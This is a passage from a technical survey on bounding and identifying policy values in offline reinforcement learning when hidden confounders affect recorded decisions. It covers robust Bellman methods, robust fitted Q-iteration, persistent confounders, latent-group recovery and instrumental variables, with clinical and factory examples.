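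A finite Λ excludes some worlds that the causal Bellman equation allows. The weights multiply recorded frequencies, so a transition that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero. On Zhang and Bareinboim's windy board, every finite Λ therefore rules out the two-square move from the top-left corner, although a player who cannot feel the wind would sometimes make it. The assumption fails there because the demonstrator's odds of stepping down fall to zero in the south wind.

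### Choosing the worst case separately for each state and action

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the exact worst case only if the set of possible worlds is rectangular, meaning that any permitted probabilities for one state and action can occur together with any permitted probabilities for the others. Suppose the analyst knew that the operator reacted to bad batches in the same way on old and new machines. The worst case for old machines might then require one reaction and the worst case for new machines another. Combining them would give a valid bound, but one lower than the value in any possible world. Computing the exact minimum over a set that is not rectangular is NP-hard in general, so there is no known efficient method.

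If the confounder is memoryless and has a separate limit in each state, this conflict between states does not arise. Actions in the same state can still conflict, because the behaviour policy's action probabilities must add up to 1 for every value of the confounder.

With two actions, the worst cases do not conflict, because a single world can be the worst case for both. For example, the clinic at Λ = 4 could have two equally large groups of patients. Clinicians treat 80% of the first group, in which 85% would recover with treatment and nobody would without it. They treat 20% of the second group, in which nobody would recover with treatment and 52.5% would without it. The clinicians in this world usually know which action will work, and their decisions produce the recorded recovery rates of 0.68 and 0.42. Treating everybody would achieve a recovery rate of 0.425 and treating nobody would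 achieve 0.263, which are the two lower bounds.

With three actions this can fail. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's counterexample has 24 records of one state and Λ = 3. The worst case for each action gives the weight β to its worst quarter of outcomes and α to the rest. Each weight implies a probability with which the behaviour policy took that action:

| Action | Records | Probability implied by β | Probability implied by α |
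|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.063 | 0.375 |
| Second | 8 | 0.143 | 0.6 |
| Third | 12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For every hidden value, the three probabilities would have to be one number from each row and add up to 1. None of the eight combinations adds up to 1 (the closest is 0.063 + 0.143 + 0.75, or about 0.96), so the bound may be too low for a policy that randomises among the actions.

### Bounds on long-run averages

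*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) gave the first method for problems without a fixed end. It uses the Bellman equation because reweighting whole episodes multiplies the uncertainty at each step. If the weight for each decision is between 0.75 and 1.5, the weight for a ten-decision episode could be anywhere from 0.06 to 58. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) compares the two approaches for episodes of fixed length. It finds that the Bellman approach, in the form of robust Markov decision processes, gives sharper lower bounds because it uses knowledge of how states follow one another.

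Kallus and Zhou instead work with a ratio for each state, ρ(s), which is how often the target policy would be in that state in the long run divided by how often the behaviour policy was. If the reward depends only on the state, the target policy's average reward is the recorded average of ρ(s) times the reward. The ratios must satisfy a balance equation:

ρ(s′) = E[ ρ(s) · π(a | s) / π_b(a | s, u) | next state is s′ ]

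The ratio for a state is an average over the states that lead to it, adjusted for how much more often the target policy takes the actions that connect them. The analyst does not know the probability π_b(a | s, u), but Λ limits it. Kallus and Zhou replace this probability with one unknown number for each combination of state, action and next state, so the number of unknowns does not grow with the dataset.

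For any proposed set of ratios, a linear programme can check whether some permitted values of the unknown numbers satisfy the balance equation. Finding the ratios with the lowest average reward is much harder, because the equation multiplies one unknown by another. Kallus and Zhou prove that the resulting bounds are sharp and that estimates from data converge to them. They solve small problems exactly with commercial optimisation software and propose an approximate gradient method for larger ones.

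Kallus and Zhou first test their bounds on a random walk between two states with rewards of 1 and 2. The behaviour policy seems to choose between two actions at random, but a hidden variable shifts the probability of each action between 1/4 and 3/4, which corresponds to Λ = 3. The true average reward is 1.5, and at Λ = 3 the bounds contain it in every version of the walk they tried.

The second test is a board of nine squares with a goal worth 1 and hazards worth −0.3. A hidden wind sometimes carries the player west, or holds the player in place when trying to go east. Kallus and Zhou computed bounds for policies that mix random moves with deliberate ones, and compared them with the true values. The estimated bounds converged as the record grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, but larger values of Λ tended to increase the error in short records. Like Zhang and Bareinboim's board of the same size,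 this one is too small to show how wide the bounds would be in practice.

In their preprint, Kallus and Zhou count fixed traits, such as a patient's socio-economic status, as memoryless confounders. They are right to leave these traits out in the published version, because clinicians who react to a fixed trait gradually steer patients with different traits into different states, and the ratio ρ then depends on the trait. Kallus and Zhou also describe their set of transition probabilities as non-rectangular, because one of their conditions links weights from different states. Later researchers treat the same problem as rectangular. Bruns-Smith and Zhou, for example, require the weights to average 1 within each state and action, which creates no link between states.

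### The same mathematics for a changing environment

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning also plans for the worst transition probabilities in a set, but usually because the environment may change after the data are collected. For example, a factory might train a program on records from new machines and use it on worn ones. The recorded frequencies were correct for the new machines, whereas confounded frequencies differ from the actions' true effects even in the environment where they were recorded.

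The difference affects what an analyst can learn and how large the set should be. A randomised trial would reveal today's breakdown rate without confounding, but not next year's. The operator's own average earnings are known from the log despite the confounding, but if the machines may change, even the value of carrying on as before is uncertain. Under confounding, the set also shrinks when an action is common. If the operator had chosen full speed on 95% of days, the highest breakdown probability at Λ = 4 would be 0.115 instead of 0.25, but there is no reason for the operator's habits to limit how much a machine wears out.

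Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, cover both problems with one model. Their Λ limits the transition probabilities directly, so that each is at most Λ times larger or smaller than its recorded frequency. Because the model does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities, the worst cases for different actions cannot conflict, and the bounds are sharp for any number of actions.

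The closed form is the same as Bruns-Smith and Zhou's with 1/Λ in place of α, but it can give very different numbers. For treatment in the clinic at Λ = 2, it gives 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.36 instead of 0.52. At Λ = 4 it gives 0.17, which is lower than the 0.34 that follows from the records with no limit on the confounder. The model permits worlds that confounding alone could not produce, because it does not account for how often the clinicians chose treatment. An analyst who is worried only about confounding should therefore not reuse a Λ chosen for the odds of an action. Bennett and colleagues do allow a different Λ for each state and action, so the analyst can choose a smaller one where an action is common.

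Bruns-Smith and Zhou make the same substitution for continuous actions such as a drug dose. The odds of one exact dose are not meaningful, so they limit the ratio of probability densities instead. Their bounds are then no longer guaranteed to be sharp.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

With two states, an analyst can solve the robust Bellman equation by hand. A patient's state may consist of dozens of measurements, and hardly any two patients share the same values. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline method, deals with this by estimating Q with a regression at each step. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's robust version first estimates how often the behaviour policy took each action in each state, which gives α. It then sets the value after the last decision to zero and works backwards. For each step it does the following:

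1. For every record, it computes G, the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state.
2. For each action, it estimates a threshold Z(s) below which the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of the values of G fall, given the state.
3. It uses the threshold to turn each G into an adjusted target whose average is the worst-case value.
4. It fits Q⁻ by regressing the adjusted targets on states and actions.
5. It chooses the action with the highest Q⁻ in each state, and passes that value back to the step before.

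To evaluate a given policy instead, the analyst replaces the highest value in the first step with the average over that policy's actions. Ordinary regression software can do all of this. The only new parts are the second and third steps and the estimate of α.

The simplest adjusted target multiplies every G below the threshold Z by 1 + Λ and sets the others to zero, so that the average of the result equals the average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of the values. It then mixes this with the original G in the proportions 1 − α and α. But Z is only an estimate, and an error in it changes the average. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and Λ is 4. The worst fifth lies below 2 and has an average of 1. If the estimated threshold is 2.5, a quarter of the records fall below it, but the method still multiplies them by 5, which gives an average of 1.56 instead of 1.

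Bruns-Smith and Zhou correct for this with a technique that statisticians call orthogonalisation. The corrected target is

α · G + (1 − α) · [ Z + (1 + Λ) · min(G − Z, 0) ]

With a threshold of 2.5, the average of the square bracket is 0.94, much closer to the true value of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it is also 0.94, while the uncorrected method gives 0.56. The average is at its maximum at the correct threshold, so a small error in the threshold Z hardly changes it. Halving the error in Z cuts the resulting error in the average to about a quarter. Any remaining error from the threshold makes the bound too low rather than too high, so the bound stays valid.

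With enough data, the learned policy's shortfall from the best worst-case value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the data cover the states and actions of every policy the learner might choose, whereas pessimistic value iteration needs data on only one good policy. Robust fitted Q-iteration protects against confounding, but its guarantee does not extend to actions that the data barely cover.

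### How well the algorithm finds the bound

Bruns-Smith and Zhou tested the correction on simulated data with 25 features, two equally common actions, four decisions and 5,000 samples. They estimated the thresholds and the values with linear models, although the true worst-case values were not linear. The table compares the versions with and without the correction over 100 trials. An action counts as wrong if it differs from the one with the best worst-case value.

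| Λ | Mean squared error, uncorrected | Mean squared error, corrected | Wrong actions, uncorrected | Wrong actions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| 5.25 | 10.9 | 0.56 | 0.39% | 0% |
| 8.5 | 50.7 | 0.71 | 2.5% | 0.00004% |
| 11.75 | 171.1 | 1.3 | 5.4% | 0.0006% |
| 15 | 432.9 | 2.7 | 8.2% | 0.004% |

The uncorrected version does badly at large Λ because it multiplies the values below the threshold by 1 + Λ, and at Λ = 15 only a sixteenth of the data fall below it. The corrected version also gets worse, with an error about nine times the 0.29 that ordinary fitted Q-iteration had at Λ = 1.

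A harder version had 100 features and only 600 samples. Even ordinary fitted Q-iteration chose the wrong action 28% of the time. At Λ = 15, the corrected method was wrong 30% of the time and the uncorrected one 48%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

These experiments contain no hidden variable. Bruns-Smith and Zhou generated the records directly and compared the estimates with a worst case they had derived mathematically. The results show that the algorithm can find the bound and that the correction is essential for large Λ. They do not test whether the bound would hold in a confounded environment. That depends on the analyst's choice of Λ and on the memoryless assumption.

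To evaluate a fixed policy, Bennett and colleagues combine the worst-case Q and the threshold with a third quantity, how often the policy would visit each state in the worst world relative to how often that state appears in the data. Small errors in the three estimates have little effect on the result, so one can calculate confidence intervals for the bounds. If some of the estimates are badly wrong, the bounds may be too wide but remain valid. For single decisions, Hess and colleagues offer a similarly efficient estimator and also use it to learn policies.

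### How the cost grows with the number of decisions

An analyst who uses Λ above 1 when there is no confounding is too cautious. Bruns-Smith and Zhou measure this excess caution as the difference between the nominal value and the lower bound, and calculate it in a simple model where the state is a single number. The next state is θ times the current one plus normally distributed noise, and the reward is proportional to the next state. Neither of the two actions has any effect in the recorded data.

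Assuming a much stronger confounder lowers the bound relatively little, because the gap between the lower bound and the nominal estimate grows at most in proportion to log Λ. For one decision between two equally common actions, the gap is 0.27 standard deviations at Λ = 2, 0.52 at Λ = 4 and 0.92 at Λ = 15.

The number of decisions can matter much more, depending on how long a disturbance lasts. A worse next state also lowers later rewards, so the worst case at an early step includes those later losses.

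| Effect of a disturbance | Growth of the cost with the horizon | Cost of 20 decisions compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fades (θ = 0.5) | Linear | 2.1 times |
| Persists (θ = 1) | Quadratic | 3.8 times |
| Grows (θ = 1.5) | Exponential | 62 times |

Exponential growth in the loss is less serious than it looks, because the nominal value of a given starting state grows at the same rate and the two stay roughly in proportion. If disturbances fade, the nominal value levels off while the loss keeps growing, so the loss will exceed the value over a long enough horizon.

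Bruns-Smith and Zhou find it surprising that the horizon is a greater challenge than the strength of the confounding at each step, and that the two do not interact. They leave open how far this holds beyond the linear model. Namkoong and colleagues likewise found that even a little confounding can heavily bias an evaluation if it affects every decision in an episode.

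## Long episodes and confounders that persist

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the hidden confounder is memoryless. This is rarely true in medicine, because an undiagnosed illness or a patient's income is usually the same at every visit. A persistent confounder can bias an evaluation far more than a memoryless one of the same strength. But it also leaves traces throughout an episode, which an analyst can sometimes use to recover it.

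### How a slight preference adds up

Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect. At the start of each episode, a coin toss sets a hidden variable U to 1 or 0. The decision-maker then chooses between two actions T times, and the return at the end equals U. The decision-maker slightly favours action 1 when U is 1 and action 0 when U is 0. If Rosenbaum's Γ is 2, the odds of action 1 are twice as high when U is 1 as when U is 0, so its probability is 0.59 when U is 1 and 0.41 when U is 0.

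Every policy is worth 0.5. To evaluate "always take action 1", inverse propensity weighting relies on the episodes in which the decision-maker took action 1 every time. Each of those choices was √Γ times as likely with U = 1 as with U = 0, so after T choices, the episodes with U = 1 outnumber those with U = 0 by Γ^(T/2) to 1.

| Decisions (Γ = 2) | Episodes with U = 1 for each one with U = 0 | Apparent return of "always action 1" | True return |
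|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

With ten decisions, "always action 0" has an apparent return of 0.03, so two equally good policies appear to be very different. In 100,000 such episodes, the decision-maker would take action 1 throughout in about 245, and about 238 of those would have a return of 1. A confidence interval around 0.97 would be narrow but would not contain the policy's true expected return.

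The preference is weak. The two actions are equally likely overall, so the sensitivity parameter Λ is only √2, about 1.41. If the environment drew a new U before each decision and used it as that step's reward, the average reward for action 1 in the data would be 0.59 regardless of episode length. When U persists, each action gives more evidence about the same hidden value, so selecting episodes by their actions comes close to selecting them by U.

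### Confounding at a single known decision

If U can affect every decision, finding the worst case means minimising over a product of unknown ratios, one for each decision. Namkoong and colleagues know of no practical way to do this, even for two to five confounded decisions. They therefore assume that U influenced only one recorded action, at a known step. For example, a doctor may rely on unrecorded impressions when admitting a patient, and the staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. U may still affect the patient's condition for the rest of the episode.

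As in Manski's bounds, the unknown is how patients who did not receive the target policy's action at the confounded step would have fared with it. Estimating this would require the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of each possible course of events under that action among these patients, divided by its probability among patients with the same recorded history who received the action.

L is unknown, but its average over the patients who received the action is 1, and its largest value is at most Γ times its smallest. The lower bound comes from the L that gives the lowest average return. Searching all such functions is impossible when the state is continuous, so Namkoong and colleagues use a duality argument to replace the search with a regression. For each history, the regression finds the number κ that minimises the average of this loss:

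- (return − κ)² if the return is above κ
- Γ · (return − κ)² if the return is below κ

With Γ = 1 this is ordinary regression, and κ is the average return. A larger Γ increases the penalty on predictions that are too high, so κ falls. An analyst can fit it with standard machine-learning software.

In the clinic with unrecorded severity, an ordinary regression would predict a recovery rate of 0.68 for treated patients. At Γ = 4, the asymmetric loss gives κ = 0.68 / (0.68 + 4 × 0.32) = 0.35. Half of the patients were treated, so the lower bound for treating everyone is 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.51. The bound at Λ = 2 was slightly higher, at 0.52, because Γ = 4 allows every world that Λ = 2 does and some others.

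A simpler bound divides every positive return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. For the clinic it gives 0.68 / 4 = 0.17, which is lower than the 0.34 obtained from the records without any assumption. The simpler bound discounts even the outcomes of patients who received the treatment, and it does not require the weights to average 1.

In a longer episode, the method multiplies each return by the propensity weights for the later decisions before running the regression. The bound is valid, but it is loose unless the confounded decision is the last one. The bound is loose because the regression treats the weighted return as a single quantity, and so allows for a hidden variable that predicts both the outcomes and the random part of the later actions.

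### Sepsis and autism in simulation

Namkoong and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each episode has five decisions, and only the first is confounded. They compared a policy that gives antibiotics on arrival with one that does not. Both policies treat the patient optimally afterwards. In the simulator, giving antibiotics on arrival is better.

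The simulated doctors were more likely to give antibiotics to patients whose hidden variable made recovery likely. At a true Γ of 2, standard evaluation overrated the policy with antibiotics and underrated the one without. The simple bounds were too wide to rank the two policies, but the regression bounds ranked them correctly.

In a second test the true Γ was 5, so the doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of patients with a favourable hidden variable and 31% of the others. The lower bound for the policy with antibiotics stayed above the upper bound for the policy without until the analyst's assumed Γ reached 5.6. With the simple bounds, the two met at 1.75. The regression method could therefore confirm the correct ranking at the true Γ, while the simple method could not. However, 5.6 is only slightly above 5, and an analyst in a real hospital would not know the true value.

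The other simulation reproduces a randomised trial with minimally verbal autistic children. The outcome is the average number of things a child says. Children start with either a therapist's language intervention or a communication device. After 12 weeks, clinicians decide which children in the therapy group should also get a device. Devices are scarce, and the clinicians tend to give them to children they expect to benefit. This selection corresponds to a true Γ of 2.

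Standard evaluation favours an adaptive policy that starts with therapy and adds a device for slow responders. In the simulator, this policy is worse than using the device from the start. The adaptive policy's lower bound at Γ = 2 shows that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. Here the bound prevents a wrong recommendation, but it does not show that starting with the device is better.

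Testing a conclusion against one confounded decision is useful even when several may be confounded, because a conclusion that fails with one also fails with more. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since the worst case over several decisions can be much lower. Namkoong and colleagues report that beyond about ten decisions, too few records match the target policy's actions for reliable estimates.

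### Limiting what the confounder does to the next state

David Bruns-Smith, in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, allows confounding at every decision but assumes that the confounder is memoryless. A second parameter, Δ, then limits how much the hidden variable can change the odds of each next state:

1/Δ ≤ [ odds of s′ given s, a and u ] ÷ [ recorded odds of s′ given s and a ] ≤ Δ

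When Δ = 1, the hidden variable U has no effect on the next state, so the nominal estimate is correct however strongly U influenced the actions. Λ alone cannot represent this case because it does not limit U's effect on outcomes. The method also requires p, the probability that U takes the first of its two values.

In the factory with unrecorded batches of raw material, 10% of recorded full-speed days end in a breakdown (odds of 0.11). With a bad batch the probability is 0.3 (odds of 0.43), so the true Δ is about 3.9. At Λ = 4 without a limit on Δ, the highest possible breakdown probability was 0.25 and the lower bound on the policy's value was 3.08. If the analyst also assumes Δ = 4 and knows that half of the batches are good, the highest probability falls to 0.18 and the bound rises to 3.84, just below the true value of 3.88. But if the analyst assumes Δ = 2, the bound is 4.60, which exceeds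 the true value.

Bruns-Smith tried the method on four small problems in which the target policy has a higher nominal value than the behaviour policy. The last column gives the Λ at which the lower bound, with no limit on Δ, falls to the behaviour policy's value. Above that Λ, the data no longer show that the target policy is better.

| Problem | Decisions | Behaviour policy | Target policy, nominal | Λ at which the improvement is no longer certain |
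|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | Below 3 |
| 8 states | 4 | −0.18 | 0.72 | 6 |
| 16 states | 8 | −0.50 | −0.36 | Below 3 |
| 22 states | 20 | −18.19 | −15.74 | Below 3 |

The second parameter helps considerably. In the problems with 8 and 22 states, any Δ up to 10 kept the lower bound above the behaviour policy's value at every Λ tested (also up to 10). In the problem with 16 states, Δ = 2 had the same effect. In the smallest problem, Δ = 2 only raised the Λ at which the improvement became uncertain.

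In the problem with 22 states, most of the gain remained when Δ was extremely large, so Δ does not account for all of it. Bruns-Smith attributes this to the further constraint that the behaviour policy's action probabilities add up to 1 for each hidden value. But the worst cases for two actions need not conflict, so fixing p at one half may also have contributed.

Practitioners cannot use the records to check whether a chosen Δ is correct, and the same is true of Λ. Bruns-Smith expects them to set Δ from their knowledge of how the system works. This seems feasible for a machine that is either working or broken, but much harder for a patient with dozens of measurements, because Δ applies to every possible next state.

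### What the memoryless assumption is worth

The same paper compares these bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which remain valid if the hidden variable persists. To make the comparison possible, Bruns-Smith confounded only the first decision and gave each method the true value of its own sensitivity parameter.

| Problem | Nominal value | Lower bound, memoryless confounder | Lower bound, possibly persistent confounder |
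|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 5 decisions | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 8 states, 4 decisions | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 16 states, 8 decisions | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |
| 22 states, 20 decisions | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |

If the confounder is memoryless and affects only the first choice, the data are biased only for the first transition. In the problem with 22 states, the bound is then just 0.3 below the nominal value. A persistent hidden variable could also affect the outcomes of all 20 steps, and the bound then falls by almost 49.

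The two columns use different sensitivity parameters, Λ for the memoryless bounds and Rosenbaum's Γ for the others, so the parameters' true values differ. As a check, Bruns-Smith set both parameters to the same number, which favours the method of Namkoong and colleagues because Γ is the stricter limit. That method's bounds improved in the two smallest problems but remained unusable in the other two.

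Bruns-Smith concludes that persistence makes evaluation far harder, even when only one decision is confounded. The direction is convincing, but the gap probably overstates the effect. The method of Namkoong and colleagues is loosest when the confounded decision comes early, and here it came first. Their propensity weights also become unreliable beyond about ten decisions, and the largest gap is in the problem with 20 decisions. A sharper method for persistent confounders might give much better bounds.

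The memoryless assumption is sometimes reasonable. Bruns-Smith gives the example of a central bank that adjusts its policy after oil price shocks, such as earthquakes in oil fields, which occur independently from one quarter to the next. Bruns-Smith warns that the assumption usually fails in medicine.

### Error that grows with the number of decisions

In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) calculate how large the error can become over an episode of H decisions. They consider confounders that affect the next state but do not directly affect the reward. Their first result, for a memoryless confounder, uses two worlds that produce identical records.

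Each step ends in a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth 0. The hidden variable is either 1 or 2, and action 1 leads to the good state only if the hidden variable is 2. The parameter ε sets the strength of the confounding. The table shows the two worlds for ε = 0.1 and 20 decisions.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that U = 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of action 1 if U = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
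| Probability of action 1 if U = 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Recorded share of action 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Recorded share of good states after action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True share of good states under "always action 1" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of "always action 1" over 20 decisions | 12 | 8 |

The two values differ by 2εH, which is 4 here. Any method that returns a single number gives the same answer for both worlds, so its error is at least εH in at least one of them, no matter how much data it has. In this example Λ is about 1.6. As ε approaches one half, Λ grows without limit, and the values approach 0 and H, the lowest and highest possible.

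A difference of 2εH grows only in proportion to the largest possible value, H, so the error per decision is constant. Existing methods have weaker guarantees. For Λ = 1 + ε, Kausik and colleagues prove that the nominal estimate and two kinds of lower bound are within order εH² of the true value. This bound is quadratic in H because the distortion at each of the H steps can also affect all later rewards.

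For one of the two lower bounds, the proof guarantees an error of at most 2εH². At Λ = 1.01, this limit is 8 for 20 decisions, where the largest possible value is 20. For 50 decisions, it equals the largest possible value, 50, so the guarantee is uninformative even though the confounding is almost negligible. Kausik and colleagues leave open whether the error can grow as fast as εH² or a better proof would bring the guarantee closer to εH.

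The guarantee covers the worst possible problem, and a bound computed from the data is usually much tighter. A simple lower bound subtracts the largest possible error from the nominal estimate. On a board of 16 squares with 8 decisions, at Λ = 2, this subtracts at least 32 from an estimate of −0.7 or lower. The bounds found by searching for the worst world compatible with the data were so much higher that the simple bound did not fit on the same graph.

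Kausik and colleagues also improve on the earlier bounds when the true transition probabilities are the same at every step. The usual backward calculation may use one worst case for the first decision and another for the second, even though both cannot hold if the probabilities never change. Their method searches for one set of transition probabilities that applies throughout. This is harder to compute, but for Λ from 1 to 50, the bound was at least as high as the earlier one from all 16 squares.

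They then adjusted a policy step by step to raise the lower bound on its value. The bound eventually exceeded the true values of both the behaviour policy and the starting policy. The policy learned at Λ = 10 was cautious, heading for a corner from squares where it was unlikely to reach the goal in 8 moves.

### Hidden memory can mislead even when decisions are random

A persistent hidden variable can cause errors even when it doesn't influence the recorded actions. Kausik and colleagues show this for fitted Q-evaluation, the version of fitted Q-iteration that evaluates a given policy.

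Their example has a good state and a bad state, and a choice between actions A and B at each of H steps. A hidden switch starts on and stays on until the first B, which turns it off permanently. While the switch is on, A always leads to the good state. In every other case, the chance of reaching the good state is 1/H. The reward is 1 for choosing A in the good state and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy picks A or B by a fair coin toss at each step, so it uses no hidden information and Λ is 1.

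The policy "always choose A" keeps the switch on and earns H. But by the eleventh decision, the switch is still on in only 1 of 1,024 recorded episodes, so in the records for that step A almost always leads to the bad state. With 1,000 decisions, the policy's true value is 1,000, but fitted Q-evaluation returns at most about 29, even with unlimited data.

Here the method makes an excellent policy look almost worthless, which is an error on the safe side. The error becomes dangerous if the rewards are reversed, so that A in the good state earns 0 and everything else earns 1. "Always choose A" is then worth 0, but the estimate is at least 971. The lower bounds for memoryless confounders equal the nominal estimate at the correct value, Λ = 1, so even an analyst who chose Λ correctly would report a lower bound of at least 971 for this policy.

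Inverse propensity weighting would be correct on average in this example, because it weights whole episodes instead of assuming that the current state contains everything relevant. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* notes that the same is true for any data in which the actions do not depend on the hidden variable. But the method can use only episodes in which the coin came up A every time, and with 1,000 decisions there would be none. An analyst could still detect that the current state leaves out something relevant, because knowing that the coin had come up A at every step so far would help to predict the next state.

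### Recovering a confounder that lasts the whole episode

The clues that cause bias in a long episode can also reveal the hidden variable. In the example where the return equals U, an analyst could guess U from the action the decision-maker took more often, tossing a coin for ties. At Γ = 2, this guess would be right in about 70% of episodes with ten decisions and more than 99% of episodes with 200. If the analyst sorted the 200-decision episodes by this guess, one group would almost always have a return of 1 and the other a return of 0, whatever the actions. The average over both groups would be close to the true 0.5.

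Kausik and colleagues turn this idea into a general method for confounders that stay fixed throughout an episode, such as a genetic condition. It has four steps:

1. Sort the episodes into groups with similar transitions, one for each value of U.
2. Estimate how common each value is from the size of its group.
3. Evaluate the target policy separately in each group with a standard method.
4. Average the results, weighted by the sizes of the groups.

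U is constant within a group, so it cannot create a spurious link between actions and outcomes there. If the sorting is correct, the policy's value is identified without a sensitivity parameter, and the estimate converges to it as the number of episodes grows.

The conditions are demanding, starting with the requirement that the analyst know how many values U can take. For any two of those values, the next-state distributions must differ clearly at some frequently visited state and action. The behaviour policy must also have tried the target policy's actions within each group of episodes that share a value of U, which becomes less likely the more strongly U influenced the decisions. If clinicians never gave a drug to patients with a certain condition, the data would not show how the drug affects those patients, even if they were sorted perfectly.

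Episodes must also be long enough for the process to settle into its usual pattern. Kausik and colleagues prove that some such condition is necessary by constructing a process that resembles a row of n switches, all off at first. Each step can change at most one switch, and the hidden variable U matters only when nearly all of them are on. Episodes shorter than n/4 steps never reach those states, so the records contain no information about U. Two processes can then produce identical records even though the values of a policy that starts with every switch on differ by almost the largest possible amount. This is partly a problem of coverage, since the records do not include the states where U matters.

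Kausik and colleagues experimented with the same sepsis simulator as Namkoong and colleagues, but with 60 decisions per episode instead of five. They hid whether each patient had diabetes, which influences both the simulated doctors' choices and the course of the patient's illness. They also withheld glucose levels, a proxy for diabetes, from the sorting step to make it harder.

Sorting the patients into groups before evaluation gave much more accurate values than ignoring the confounder. A sorting algorithm designed for mixtures of decision processes generally did better than standard expectation–maximisation with random starting values. The better sorting also helped when Kausik and colleagues used the groups to improve a policy.

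The simulator suits the method because diabetes has only two values and never changes during an episode. A condition that varies by degree or worsens over time would not produce clear groups. If doctors also reacted to new hidden information at each step, decisions would still be confounded within the groups, and the analyst would need bounds for each group.

Even with perfect groups, choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. The deployed policy does not have access to U, so it must do well on average over all the groups, and finding the best such policy is NP-hard. Kausik and colleagues instead improve a policy gradually, which may produce one that is only locally best. They also suggest learning a separate policy for each group and working out a new patient's group after deployment. This would require treating the patient for some time before knowing which policy to follow.

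## Extra variables that make the value identifiable

When an analyst cannot recover the hidden confounder from long episodes, another recorded variable may still narrow the interval for a policy's value to a single number. An instrument, such as random assignment to one of the clinic's two teams, affects the outcome only through the action. Proxies are recorded variables that reflect the confounder, such as the results of imperfect tests for a disease. A mediator carries the action's whole effect on the outcome. These methods replace the sensitivity parameter Λ with assumptions about the extra variable, only some of which the records can confirm.

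### An exact answer from two teams

Without further assumptions, using the clinic's two teams only narrows the interval for the value of "treat everybody" to between 0.415 and 0.765. One more assumption identifies the value exactly.

| Per 1,000 patients of each team | First team | Second team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 650 | 350 | 300 |
| Treated and recovered | 415 | 265 | 150 |
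| Untreated | 350 | 650 | 300 |
| Untreated and recovered | 120 | 300 | 180 |

The first team treats 300 more patients than the second, and 150 more of its treated patients recover. If the 300 extra patients have the same mix of severity as everybody else, the recovery rate under "treat everybody" is 150/300 = 0.5. The second team leaves 300 more patients untreated, and 180 more of its untreated patients recover, so the same calculation gives 180/300 = 0.6 for "treat nobody", and both rates are correct.

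The extra assumption, which Fu and colleagues call independent compliance, is that the instrument changes the probability of an action by the same amount for every value of the hidden confounder. It holds in this example because the first team's treatment rate is 30 percentage points higher for both mild and severe patients. If the first team instead treated 90% of mild and 30% of severe patients, and the second treated 40% and 20%, the first team would still treat 300 more patients, but five in six of these would have mild disease. The calculation would then give 0.7 with treatment and 0.8 without, both 0.2 too high.

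The ranking is still right in that case, but only because treatment does equal harm in both groups. If treatment lowered the recovery rate by 0.1 in mild patients and raised it by 0.3 in severe ones, treating everybody would raise the average rate by 0.1, but the calculation would give a fall of 0.03.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a shorter way to calculate the treatment's effect, the Wald formula, which divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in treatment rates. The first team's overall recovery rate is 0.535 and the second's is 0.565, and their treatment rates differ by 0.30, so the effect is −0.03 / 0.30 = −0.1. For problems with many decisions, the survey also describes replacing the independent compliance assumption with the assumption that the confounder adds the same amount to the next state whatever the action.

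The survey's practical example is the admission of newborns to intensive care. Hospitals decide which infants to admit partly from signs of severity that nobody records. The instrument is the difference in travel time to a specialist provider. An analyst can use the records to check that travel time affects admissions, but not that it affects infants' health only through admission. A long journey in an emergency might itself do harm.

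### An instrument at every decision

Fu and colleagues extend the method to sequences of decisions. At each step, the file contains an instrument Z with one value for each of the K possible actions, like a recommendation that the decision-maker usually follows. The confounder must be memoryless. Two quantities come from the records:

- Θ(s, z) is the probability of recommendation z in state s.
- Δ(s, a) is the compliance, meaning how much more often the behaviour policy takes action a when the instrument recommends it than, on average, when it recommends something else.

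They combine these into a weight for each record:

ω = m · π(A | S) / ( Δ(S, A) · Θ(S, Z) )

Here m is 1 if the action followed the recommendation and −1/(K − 1) if it did not. For "treat everybody" in the clinic, a treated patient has weight 1/(0.3 × 0.5) = 6.67 with the first team and −6.67 with the second. Untreated patients have weight 0. The negative weights correspond to the subtraction in the table. Ordinary propensity weighting would give every treated patient a weight of 2.

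The value function then satisfies a weighted Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = E[ ω · ( Y + γ V^π(S′) ) | s ]

A second formula avoids the value function. It uses the density ratio ρ(s), a discounted version of the ratio for each state in Kallus and Zhou's method:

(1 − γ) · (value of π) = E[ ω · ρ(S) · Y ]

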